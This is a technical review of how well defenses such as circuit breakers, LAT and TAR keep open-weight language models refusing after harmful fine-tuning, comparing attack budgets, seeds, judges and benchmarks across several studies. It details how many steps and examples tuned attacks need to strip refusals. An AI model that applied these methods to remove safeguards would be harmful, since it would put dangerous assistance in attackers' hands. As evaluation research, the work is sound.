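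Judges of this kind would count RR's nonsense as compliance, making the defense appear to fail too early. *GuidedBench* (2025) lists garbled text among its false positives, the cases where a judge wrongly reports a harmful answer. Simko and colleagues suspected the same error when their two judges disagreed about circuit breakers.

A low count of harmful answers can also result from garbled text rather than safety. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers pushed a model's activations in a harmful direction with increasing force and counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent. Beyond a certain point the count fell because the model was producing fewer coherent answers of any kind, though most of those that remained were harmful. A fine-tuning attack on an RR model could show a similar dip if the training damaged the model's ability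 to write coherently before it restored harmful answers.

One solution is to give garbled answers their own category. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts answers into refusals, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent text, and leaves the incoherent ones out of its rates. If a model gives 60 garbled answers, 30 refusals and 10 harmful answers, leaving out the garbled ones raises its compliance rate from 10 to 25 percent. The 10 percent rate describes what an attacker gets from a single attempt at each request, while 25 percent is closer to what they could get by discarding garbled answers and trying again. A study of circuit breakers should therefore report the share of garbled answers alongside either rate.

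Fixed rules can detect garbled text without another language model. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues used rules about an answer's length, characters, word variety and repeated phrases. Telling a refusal from a harmful answer is harder. People who checked the judge in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that it had labeled many refusals as compliance but rarely made the opposite error.

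### Loss of general ability

Fine-tuning can make a model willing to answer anything but less able to answer well. Hossain and colleagues therefore limited the loss of accuracy to a tenth on one test, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When they removed this limit, some of the attacked models scored as very harmful but might no longer give an attacker much practical help. MMLU-Pro seems to be a fair proxy for other abilities. When accuracy on it fell by at least a tenth, scores on tests of conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions fell by as much in 79 to 89 percent of cases.

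Capability also matters when judging a defense, because a model that can't answer anything will look safe. Dahlgren and Muhamed found a clear case of this. They ran four full fine-tuning attacks, each with 500 steps and a batch size of 8, and tested the models every 100 steps. They measured safety by the error rate on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, and capability by the average accuracy on MMLU and two other question sets, one about common misconceptions and one about science.

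| Model | Average of safety × capability |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary safety training | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with RR | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

TAR, the defense trained against simulated fine-tuning, would have looked excellent on a test of safety alone, with an average safety score of 0.917, but its capability score was only 0.144. Random guessing on WMDP-Bio's four-option questions would give an error rate of 0.75, so TAR's higher rate suggests that the model often failed to produce a readable answer. Dahlgren and Muhamed give TAR's total as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another, but it ranks last with either figure.

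The other three scores are too close to support a ranking. LAT leads the ordinary model by 0.005, but reducing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved the ordinary model's score by 0.022. The comparison also mixes two generations of Llama. Developers use circuit breakers and LAT to prevent harmful answers to jailbreaks, not to remove biology knowledge, so a knowledge test is weak evidence of whether refusals survived fine-tuning.

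TamperTest's 100-step interval between measurements is another limitation. All the ordinary models in the onset study had failed by step 25, well before TamperTest's first measurement during an attack. Its scores describe what happens over hundreds of steps and don't distinguish a defense that fails at step 10 from one that fails at step 90. They also depend on how much a model had learned before the attack. A small model that never learned much biology gets a high safety score without any defense.

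The choice of capability test matters too. Qi and colleagues (2025) ran a wider set of tests on the second version of the TAR model before any attack. MMLU accuracy had fallen moderately, from 65.7 to 55.0 percent. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems had fallen from 74.4 to 4.8 percent, largely because the model wrote nonsense. It also gave nonsense answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". The share of general harmful requests that it answered fully had risen from 4.3 to 18.8 percent on one test. TAR, which targeted hazardous biology, had apparently weakened the model's ordinary refusals.

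### Seeds, training software and prompt templates

Even with a good measure, a single run can mislead. Qi and colleagues repeated published tests of TAR and RepNoise, a method from *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) designed to push internal states on harmful text toward random noise. Small changes to the tests were enough to reverse the published conclusions. Qi and colleagues did not test RR or LAT, but the same sources of variation affect any fine-tuning test.

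Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that TAR was the first method to remain robust under their rigorous testing, which included attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the attacks for 1,000 steps each, using the original model and code. They changed only the random order of the training examples and ran each attack five times. Before the attacks, the TAR-trained model scored about 25 percent on WMDP-Bio, no better than guessing. In the original tests, two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45 percent. In the new tests, the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60 percent, not far from the 71 percent the model scored before TAR.

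The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the first test was accurate but happened to favor the defense. Tamirisa and colleagues had meant to shuffle the examples, but Qi and colleagues found that data-loading software could undo the shuffling and override the chosen seed. RepNoise was just as sensitive, as Rosati and colleagues themselves reported. It withstood three epochs of an attack with one seed, but the same settings defeated it in one epoch with another.

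This variation helps the attacker, who can try again after a failure. If an attack works in one run out of five, someone who runs it five times has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once, and someone who runs it ten times has an 89 percent chance. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend repeating each attack with several seeds and reporting the defense's worst result.

The choice of training software can affect results as much as the random seed. RepNoise lost its advantage over the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a widely used library. The original code computed the loss on every token, including the request and the filler used to pad short examples. The replacement computed it only on the answers, so the attack no longer trained the model to predict the other tokens. The original data were also flawed because about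 75 percent of the test questions appeared in the training and attack sets. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with separate data and again found no significant benefit from RepNoise.

The prompt template, meaning the wording and markup around a question, can hide knowledge that a model still has. The standard version of WMDP-Bio presents each question as plain text and checks which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. The first version of the TAR model scored about 25 percent on this test. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama-3's conversation format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers. Accuracy rose above 45 percent without any fine-tuning. In the standard test, adding only the beginning-of-text marker raised accuracy from 24.0 to 39.8 percent. The second version of TAR fixed this weakness, scoring between 24 and 28 percent in all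 four formats they tried, but it is also the version that wrote nonsense about microbiology.

Training on unrelated data can also test whether a defense removed knowledge or only suppressed it. If a model regains an ability from data that contain nothing about it, the ability was probably still there. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's harmful behavior. The TAR model's biology score also largely recovered after training on text that the defense was not meant to affect.

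Averaging results across attacks can also hide a failure. The main published result for TAR was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on the same kind of fine-tuning with the same data. The two that used LoRA largely broke the defense, but they had only 7 percent of the weight in the average.

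## How many steps and examples restore compliance, compared with ordinary refusal training?

No published experiment appears to test circuit breakers, LAT and ordinary refusal training against the same attack and record the step at which each fails. Three studies cover parts of that comparison, with very different amounts of fine-tuning. Their results are consistent with circuit breakers delaying compliance by a few hundred examples but giving no lasting protection. LAT failed within 16 steps in the only test of its refusals, but that test doesn't show whether it lasts longer than ordinary refusal training.

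| Study | Harmful examples | Steps | Defenses of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 16 or 64 | 2 to 16 | RR, LAT, TAR, extra refusal training |
| *HARC* | A rising number, past 400 | One measurement every 20 steps | RR, extra refusal training |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 541 | About 170 or 340 | RR, TAR |

### Two to sixteen steps

Che and colleagues attacked nine public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had some form of training to refuse harmful requests:

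- the original model from Meta
- the RR model that Zou and colleagues released
- the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released
- a control from the same team, with additional refusal training and no LAT
- a TAR model for refusals
- two more models with additional refusal training
- a model that had learned to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun

The ninth had training to comply with any request, so its scores show how a model without refusals does on the same test.

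The fine-tuning attacks all used batches of 8. The harmful examples came from a part of Sheshadri and colleagues' collection held out for testing.

| Kind of training | Distinct examples | Epochs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, harmful examples | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning, harmful examples | 64 | 1 | 8 |
| LoRA, harmful examples | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| LoRA, harmful examples | 64 | 1 | 8 |
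| LoRA, harmful examples (two versions) | 64 | 2 | 16 |
| LoRA, harmless chats | 64 | 2 | 16 |

By the paper's count, these fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes through the network, compared with at least 5,120 forward passes for the prompt attack GCG.

Che and colleagues scored the answers with StrongREJECT and concluded that every safety-tuned model could be broken. Fine-tuning and Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs, were especially effective. Their results chart has one column for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning, so it doesn't give separate scores for 16 and 64 examples, or for 2 and 16 steps.

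The LAT model scored 0 on direct requests. The two kinds of harmful fine-tuning raised its score by 0.20 and 0.21, while none of the five single-turn prompt attacks raised it by more than 0.09. The TAR model started at 0.08. One kind of fine-tuning raised its score by 0.26, and the other had almost no effect. At least one kind raised the RR model's score by 0.17 or more and the original model's by 0.21 or more. These differences are too small to rank the models, given that only one copy of each was tested.

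A rise of 0.2 looks small next to the 0.90 that the uncensored model scored on direct requests. It is also an average, so it could come from full answers to a fifth of the requests or weak answers to all of them. However, harmful fine-tuning lowered the uncensored model's score, by 0.11 in one case and 0.79 in the other. That model had few refusals left to lose, so the training must have made its answers less useful. The same damage may have limited the rise in the defended models' scores, in which case the scores understate how willing those models became to comply.

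Cascade raised the LAT model's score by 0.43, about twice the increase from fine-tuning, and the TAR model's score by 0.38. At these budgets, an attacker with a good enough prompt attack did not need to change the weights.

Che and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether tampering with a model can reveal weaknesses to prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Fine-tuning did better than the single-turn prompt attacks on all eight safety-tuned models, which was enough for that purpose. They didn't need to know when each model began to fail, and they didn't measure it. They also found no clear correlation between how well prompt attacks and tampering attacks worked across the nine models. Nine models are too few to rule out a correlation, but resistance to prompt attacks is not yet evidence that a model resists fine-tuning.

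### LAT and its control

The LAT model and its refusal-trained control are the most closely matched pair in the experiment because one team made both from the same original model. If the LAT model had clearly scored lower than the control after the same attack, the perturbations in its training would have been the likely reason.

The published results don't allow that comparison, because the chart labels the three models with extra refusal training RT1, RT2 and RT3, and the paper's list of models doesn't say which is the control. The experiment does show that neither model in the pair withstood an attacker with at most 64 examples and 16 steps.

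Even with the labels, fixed budgets would not answer the main question, because both models could count as broken after 16 steps even if one had taken several times as many steps to break as the other.

A difference between the two final scores would also be hard to explain, because the LAT model had the embedding training too and there is only one trained copy of each model. Another run of the same method might produce a model that is easier or harder to attack.

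The choice of attack data also matters, because the attack trained the model on answers from the same collection that LAT had used to make such answers less probable. This could favor the defense, since the answers start out very improbable and their probability has to rise further. It could also favor the attacker. In ordinary training, the gradient on a token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The gradient is therefore about twice as large for a token at 1 percent as for one at 50 percent, so the first steps act most strongly on the answers that LAT had suppressed. An attack with unrelated examples would show which effect is larger.

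Stephen Casper, who worked on both LAT and the tampering study, said in the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* that LAT had helped but had not solved the problem in the way he had hoped. He was talking about LAT in general, not fine-tuning in particular.

There seems to be no published curve showing how a LAT model's compliance with harmful requests rises with each fine-tuning step. TamperTest and the retraining experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues both dealt with knowledge rather than refusals.

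### Circuit breakers at 160 and 400 examples

The one such curve for circuit breakers is in an appendix to *HARC*, which introduces a defense of the same name. The defense trains a model so that its internal signals for harmfulness and refusal always occur together. To compare it with RR, the team trained a new RR model from Llama-3.1-8B, following the published recipe. They then fine-tuned the defended models on harmful examples and measured attack success every 20 steps.

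Within roughly 160 harmful examples, the HARC model behaved like the undefended model, much like a model with ordinary refusal training. The RR model partially resisted up to about 400 examples, 2.5 times as many.

This is the best available evidence that circuit breakers outlast refusal training. It has several weak points:

- The description of the attack gives no batch size, so the numbers of examples can't be converted into steps.
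- The attack used harmful requests and answers that the team had produced for another part of the study, which worked with 300 harmful requests. A count of 400 therefore probably includes repeats.
- "In part" covers a wide range. The text doesn't give the RR model's compliance at 160 or 300 examples, when an attacker might already have had much of what they wanted.
- The result comes from one RR model. When the team applied RR to Qwen-2.5-7B, it did little even against prompts, lowering the average harmfulness score from 0.632 to 0.509 after a longer round of training. A delay measured on Llama may not carry over to other families.

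The team attributes the delay to RR changing more of the model. RR changes the direction of the whole activation vector at two layers, while HARC adjusts activations only along a few chosen directions, which helps it preserve general ability but leaves the attacker little to undo. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared only a handful of complete methods and didn't vary the extent of the change while holding everything else constant.

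Averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, the HARC model had a lower harmfulness score than the RR model (0.092 versus 0.120, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the RR model lasted longer under fine-tuning. A developer who compared only jailbreak scores would therefore have chosen the defense that is easier to remove by fine-tuning.

RepBend, another defense that was also tested, likewise shifts internal states away from harmful directions. Its attack success rate stayed at zero throughout the fine-tuning, but the team didn't count this as a success because, before any attack, it already refused 88 percent of the harmless requests on one test, compared with 11 percent for the original model.

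### Circuit breakers after hundreds of steps

Tamirisa and colleagues made the most direct comparison of RR with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct when they included RR among the baselines for TAR. They ran five full fine-tuning attacks on each model. Every attack trained for ten epochs on the same 541 chats, in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. Four attacks used batches of 32, or about 170 steps, and one used batches of 16, or about 340 steps.

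They measured the success rate of jailbreak prompts from HarmBench before and after fine-tuning. The MT-Bench scores are from before the attacks.

| Model | MT-Bench | Success before | Success after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% | 57.8 |
| The same model with RR | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% | 83.4 |
| The same model with TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% | 32.5 |
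| Zephyr-7B, trained against GCG attacks | 6.0 | 25.0% | 78.3% | 53.3 |
| Llama-2-7B with RepNoise | 6.2 | 18.8% | 74.5% | 55.7 |

Only the first three rows share a base model, so comparisons with the last two reflect differences between model families as well as the effect of the defense. The paper's text gives slightly different figures, with TAR at 61.7 percent and other baselines above 77 percent, but the order of the three Llama-3 models is the same.

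Before the attacks, the RR model had the best score in the table, complying about a tenth as often as the original model. Afterward it had the worst, complying 12 points more often than the original. Any delay RR provides therefore ends within a few hundred steps.

It is less certain that RR leaves a model worse off than ordinary refusal training does. The table averages five attacks without a measure of spread, and the attacks differ only in batch size and optimizer settings, so they are closer to one repeated attack than to five independent ones. Garbled text may also have inflated the figure, given how HarmBench's judge tends to treat it, but Tamirisa and colleagues report neither the share of garbled answers nor MT-Bench scores after the attacks. It is safer to conclude only that RR showed no remaining advantage.

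The figures also combine two attacks, because the test prompts were themselves jailbreaks. The 72.5 percent success rate is for fine-tuning the model and then using a jailbreak prompt, so it doesn't measure how often plain requests would succeed.

This result is compatible with the curve in *HARC* when the budgets are compared by the number of harmful examples shown, counting repeats. Che and colleagues showed each model at most 128. The RR model in *HARC* partly resisted until about 400. Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks used 5,410, more than ten times as many. A defense that delays an attack by a few hundred examples would therefore appear effective in the *HARC* test but not in Tamirisa and colleagues' test.

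The smallest budget is harder to reconcile with *HARC*, because Che and colleagues called models broken at fewer examples than the 160 that ordinary refusal training withstood there. Che and colleagues counted a partial rise in the score as failure, whereas *HARC* counted only a complete return to undefended behavior. The studies also used different models and attack data, so 160 and 400 are better read as a ratio than as thresholds that would hold for another attacker.

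### Training against simulated attacks

In the refusal version of TAR, each training step simulates a 64-step attack that uses full fine-tuning on harmful answers. At regular points in the attack, for example every fourth step, TAR computes its safety loss, which is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. It averages the gradients of these losses, adds the gradient of the retain loss, and applies the result to the weights from before the attack. An exact calculation would include how changing the original weights alters the attack, but that takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift. For example, if the attack moves a weight from 1.0 to 1.4 and the safety gradient at 1.4 is 2, a step size of 0.1 moves the original weight from 1.0 to 0.8, ignoring the retain loss. The next simulated attack starts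 from the new weights.

Tamirisa and colleagues trained the refusal model for 100 steps, simulating 6,400 steps of attack in total. They then fine-tuned it on harmless data for another 100 steps to repair its general ability. By comparison, RR needs 150 ordinary training steps.

By the end of training, the model preferred the refusal to the harmful answer in nearly every pair throughout all 64 steps of the simulated attacks. Yet the five test attacks still raised its compliance to 63.9 percent. They used different data and ran for more steps, but with smaller batches, so they presented only about a third more examples in total. The test measure was also harder, because the model had to refuse jailbreak prompts in its own words rather than prefer a given refusal to a given harmful answer.

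The test by Che and colleagues also suggests that short attacks can succeed if they differ from the ones simulated in training. Their longest attack had 16 steps, a quarter of the length that TAR had trained against, but one of the two kinds of fine-tuning still raised the TAR model's score by 0.26.

After fine-tuning, TAR had the lowest compliance of the three Llama-3 models, 8.6 points below the original. But before any fine-tuning, it complied with jailbreak prompts more than twice as often as the original, and it lost 1.8 points on MT-Bench. Tamirisa and colleagues say that compliance before the attack was not their priority, and suggest combining TAR with a strong initial defense such as RR.

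Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how attackers behave. Suppose a share q of harmful attempts use a fine-tuned copy of the model, and the rest use jailbreak prompts on the released version. The average success rates, in percent, follow from the table:

ordinary refusal training = 14.7 + 57.8q

RR = 1.4 + 83.4q

TAR = 31.4 + 32.5q

RR has the lowest rate when q is below about 0.52, the original model when q is between about 0.52 and 0.66, and TAR when q is above about 0.66. With open weights, q could be large because fine-tuned copies are easy to share.

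The crossing points depend heavily on RR's 84.8 percent. If garbled answers account for all of the excess over the original model's 72.5 percent, then RR does better than ordinary refusal training at every value of q below 1. TAR would then do better than RR only if more than about 78 percent of attempts used a fine-tuned copy.

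## Do the defenses help when the attacker tunes the settings or trains longer?

An attacker whose first attempt fails can change the training settings and try again, or keep training. Che and colleagues stopped after 16 steps, and the longest attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues ran on circuit breakers lasted about 340. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues, who built TamperBench, searched for the most effective settings against each model. After these attacks, the released RR and LAT models refused about as rarely as the undefended one. That same year, Zloczower and colleagues trained for up to 3,375 steps against six other defenses, and every defended model ended up more harmful than it had been at release.

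### How TamperBench tunes its attacks

The 21 models in TamperBench's main comparison come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have up to about eight billion weights each. The nine attacks fall into five kinds.

| Kind of attack | Versions | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful fine-tuning | 2 | Trains on harmful requests and answers, with LoRA or full fine-tuning |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 1 | Trains on harmful requests and answers in another language |
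| Jailbreak-tuning | 3 | Trains the model to comply when a jailbreak accompanies the request |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 2 | Trains on ordinary text, with LoRA or full fine-tuning |
| Embedding attack | 1 | Leaves the weights alone and computes vectors to add to the input |

For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings. The training data held 1,350 examples, and the maximum number of training steps ranged from 16 to 1,024. The search software used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings, so more trials tested promising ones. The embedding attack ran with a single combination of settings, because one run took about as much computing time as a whole 40-trial search for a fine-tuning attack.

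Hossain and colleagues then discarded every trial that cost the model more than a tenth of its original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. Suppose a model starts at 45 percent, so that the limit is 40.5 percent, and three trials give these invented results:

| Trial | StrongREJECT score | MMLU-Pro | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 30% | No |
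| 2 | 0.88 | 41% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.80 | 44% | Yes |

The reported score would be 0.88. Without the limit it would be 0.95, but the model would have lost a third of its accuracy. In a real case from an earlier version of the paper, Hossain and colleagues maximized harmfulness alone, and full fine-tuning cut one defended model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 40 percent to zero.

This procedure estimates the best result an attacker could get, but it doesn't measure how much a defense delays the attacker. The winning trial may have run for 16 steps or for 1,024, and both count the same. Picking the best of 40 trials also favors lucky ones, which inflates every model's score a little. Differences between models are therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

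### Five defended versions of one model

Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the weights each defense's developers released. The defenses included RR, LAT, TAR and ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse even while an adversary removes the part of its activations associated with refusing.

The fifth was contrastive representation learning (CRL), the extension of circuit breakers by Simko and colleagues. CRL draws harmful states together and separates them from harmless ones with a triplet loss:

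loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is the distance between two states. The anchor a is the state that training is adjusting, p is a state a should be close to, and n is a state a should be far from. The margin m sets how much farther from a n must be than p. If d(a, p) = 3, d(a, n) = 5 and m = 4, the loss is 2, and it reaches zero once n is at least 7 away from a. The tuned attacks succeeded despite the hope that an attacker would need more training to close the gap between harmful and harmless states.

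The undefended model and CRL both averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks. Each of the five defended models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it.

After the malicious attacks, the RR and LAT models refused about 9 to 13 percent of harmful requests, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model. StrongREJECT combines refusals with the quality of the answers:

score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

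where refused is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the judge grades the other two qualities from 1 to 5. The undefended model answered 90 percent of requests and averaged 0.85, so its answers must have averaged about 0.85 ÷ 0.90 = 0.94. If the RR and LAT models gave answers of the same quality, their averages would fall between about 0.82 and 0.86. This is an estimate, and it would be too high for RR if the attacked model still wrote garbled text. The refusal rates alone are enough to show that neither defense preserved much of the model's tendency to refuse.

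TAR was the only defense with a clear effect on the worst case, which it lowered by 0.12. But it also cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45 to 18 percent before any attack. Guessing would score about 10 percent, since the questions have ten options. In the earlier version of the paper, where TAR scored 16 percent, 22 percent of its answers didn't contain the requested letter. Having a language model grade the answers raised the score to 24 percent, while the other defenses all scored at least 40. TAR had evidently damaged the model's knowledge or reasoning ability as well as its answer formatting.

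The limit on lost accuracy may also have made TAR look stronger. Hossain and colleagues measured accuracy on 560 questions. A tenth of the undefended model's score is about 25 questions, while a tenth of TAR's is about 10. An attack that made either model lose 15 correct answers would be within the limit for the undefended model but over it for TAR, so it would count only against the undefended model.

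### The choice of judge

Hossain and colleagues used both of StrongREJECT's automatic scorers, a large language model that grades each answer with a rubric and a small model trained to predict the overall grade. In their second set of scores, TAR got 0.41 and the undefended model got 0.76. Those scores alone would suggest that TAR is a strong defense against tuned attacks.

A model can also score low because it complies but writes poor answers. In the earlier version of the paper, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.69 after malicious attacks and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.83, although they refused at similar rates (15 and 12 percent). The smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing. TAR's weak general ability could lower its score in the same way, but that isn't the whole explanation, because in that version TAR also refused 32 percent of the time after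 the attacks, compared with 15 percent for the undefended model.

Hossain and colleagues also built their own TAR model from the original code and ran the five test attacks from TAR's paper. Their model averaged 0.717, compared with 0.760 for the undefended model, so TAR had a small advantage under the conditions its developers chose.

### How a stronger attack changed the ranking

In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues identified CRL, which they called Triplet at the time, as a leading defense. By June, they had changed the benchmark and concluded that current defenses largely fail against tuned attacks.

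| | February version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for direct harmful fine-tuning | 64 | 1,350 |
| Longest direct harmful fine-tuning | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
| Harmful share of jailbreak-tuning data | 2% | 100% |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 140 | 560 |
| Undefended model, malicious average | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| CRL, malicious average | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| TAR, reduction in the worst case | 0.21 | 0.12 |

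CRL's advantage of 0.25 disappeared, and TAR's shrank by almost half. The low share of harmful data in the February version came from research on fine-tuning services, where an attacker has to hide the harmful examples from the provider. An attacker who has the model's weights has no reason to hide them, so the June version is closer to the threat these defenses face.

Several parts of the benchmark changed together, so the comparison can't show which one mattered most. The February accuracy limit was also less precise. With 140 questions, a model that started at 44 percent would fail after answering seven fewer correctly, so chance alone could rule out a good attack.

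In a smaller experiment in the February version, Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials to search for the best settings for harmful LoRA fine-tuning of an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 64 examples. The best trials scored about 0.63. Letting the search choose among more kinds of optimizer didn't improve the result. Using 3,000 examples, nearly 50 times as many, raised the best scores modestly, to about 0.70, with a similar loss of ability.

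Even in February, the worst case gave little reason to rely on CRL, since the best attack against it scored only 0.01 below the best attack on the undefended model. CRL's low average meant that more attacks failed, so an attacker would have had to try several before finding one that worked. This delayed attackers only until someone found and shared the right attack.

### Harmless training and weaker attacks

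CRL did help against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 in the June version compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents might keep more of the original refusals by starting from a CRL model. The benefit is partial, because the search for the harmless training that did the most damage still found settings that weakened CRL.

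Two defenses also reduced the harm when Hossain and colleagues deliberately weakened a malicious attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2 percent of its data harmful. With batches of 16, for example, such an attack would use 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. One defense was Booster, which trains a model so that a single harmful step improves its harmful answers as little as possible. The other was a variant of TAR whose simulated attacks last one step instead of 64. Hossain and colleagues didn't include RR or LAT in this test.

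These results may explain why defenses often do well in their developers' own tests. A defense can make the first steps of harmful fine-tuning less effective without changing the final result of a longer or better-tuned attack.

### Training for 3,375 steps

Zloczower and colleagues changed little besides the length of training. They applied six defenses designed specifically to resist harmful fine-tuning to each of four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then attacked every defended model with LoRA at three learning rates, which set the size of each weight update. This gave 72 runs on defended models, and they did 12 more on undefended models for comparison.

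| Defense | What the developer trains the model to do |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | Keep refusing while an adversary disturbs its activations |
| VAA | Keep refusing while an adversary disturbs its weights, with extra attention to the examples it handles worst |
| SAM-unlearning | Unlearn harmful answers in a way that survives small changes to the weights |
| Booster | Gain as little as possible from a simulated harmful step |
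| CTRAP | Lose its ability to hold ordinary conversations after a simulated harmful step |
| SDD | Answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so that retraining it also damages its ability to follow instructions |

The first four defenses are designed to keep an attacker from making the model harmful. CTRAP and SDD allow that but are designed to make the resulting model useless.

Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints during each run, close together at first, then farther apart. At each checkpoint, they used StrongREJECT to score the answers to 1,000 harmful requests from outside the training data. They measured capability as average accuracy on four question sets totaling 600 questions.

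Harmfulness was higher at the end of training than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. That count includes even tiny increases, and the increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. After three epochs on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so training had erased nearly all the difference the defenses made.

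The results on other models were less uniform. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | No more than 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

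The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable, as the attacker wanted. Under the attack on CTRAP, the model lost some capability, but far from all of it. VAA did better on Qwen3, where harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell, while capability dropped to about what guessing would score on four-option questions. An attacker could have stopped near the peak, so the final harmfulness score understates how harmful a model they could have obtained.

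VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general pattern. Harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defense reduced Zephyr's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. If guessing scores about 0.25, the released model kept less than half of the original's margin over chance, and that loss would affect every user. The same defense failed on the other three models, so the result may depend on something particular to Zephyr or to this one copy of it.

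Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed and used the same harmful data for all of them. The only settings they tested were the three learning rates. A search like TamperBench's or a fourth epoch of training might have broken VAA on Zephyr.

The early checkpoints also overstate how many steps a short attack needs. Each run began with very small updates and increased them gradually, on a schedule planned for all 3,375 steps, whereas someone planning a 50-step attack would use larger updates from the start. The onset in these curves therefore can't be compared with the 10 to 25 steps that ordinary models lasted in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

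### How far the result applies to RR and LAT

Zloczower and colleagues chose the six defenses from fifteen that they surveyed, and neither RR nor LAT was among the fifteen. The argument for applying their result more widely is that they found the same weakness in every defense they surveyed. The developer trains the model to withstand a limited attack, such as a disturbance below a certain size or a short simulated fine-tuning run, but nothing keeps a real attacker within those limits.

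This argument fits LAT well. Vaccine, one of the six, also trains a model to refuse while an adversary disturbs its activations. LAT's own formula shows how far such training can help against fine-tuning. Suppose an attacker retrains only the lower layers, turning f into f*. For a text x, the model's output becomes

g(f*(x)) = g(f(x) + δ), where δ = f*(x) − f(x)

The attack has the same effect on this text as a disturbance δ of the kind LAT trains against. A well-trained LAT model should still refuse while δ stays within the bound ε, but δ can grow with every step. As an invented example, if ε were 2 and each step moved the activations by 0.1 in the same direction, the attack would reach the bound after 20 steps. Real steps are less regular. An attacker can also retrain the upper layers, g, which LAT doesn't disturb during its inner search.

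The argument is weaker for RR, which doesn't simulate an attacker. The most similar defense in the survey is RepNoise, which also tries to make harmful internal states useless. Zloczower and colleagues tested no defense of this kind, so their experiment gives little direct information about how quickly RR would fail.

The better evidence for both methods comes from testing them directly. TamperBench attacked the released RR and LAT models for up to 1,024 steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues found that RR had no advantage left after a few hundred steps. Training for three times as many steps would be unlikely to restore it.

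O'Brien and colleagues view the two methods more favorably. They used circuit breakers as a baseline because they read earlier benchmarks as showing that no method resisted tampering better, and they credited LAT with modest further gains. Their own experiments tested ways to suppress biology knowledge, so their judgment may not apply to refusals. It also doesn't contradict the results above, because even the best available method can fail if an attacker trains for long enough.

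### What a delay would have to cost

Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defenses mostly delay harmful fine-tuning. A delay could still be useful if it leads some attackers to give up, run out of money or make mistakes. That depends on how large the delay is and how much an attacker has to spend to get past it.

The delay may be small. In most of their defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers find that the best ones last several hundred. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after thousands of steps, but changed this to hundreds in the version they published in 2025.

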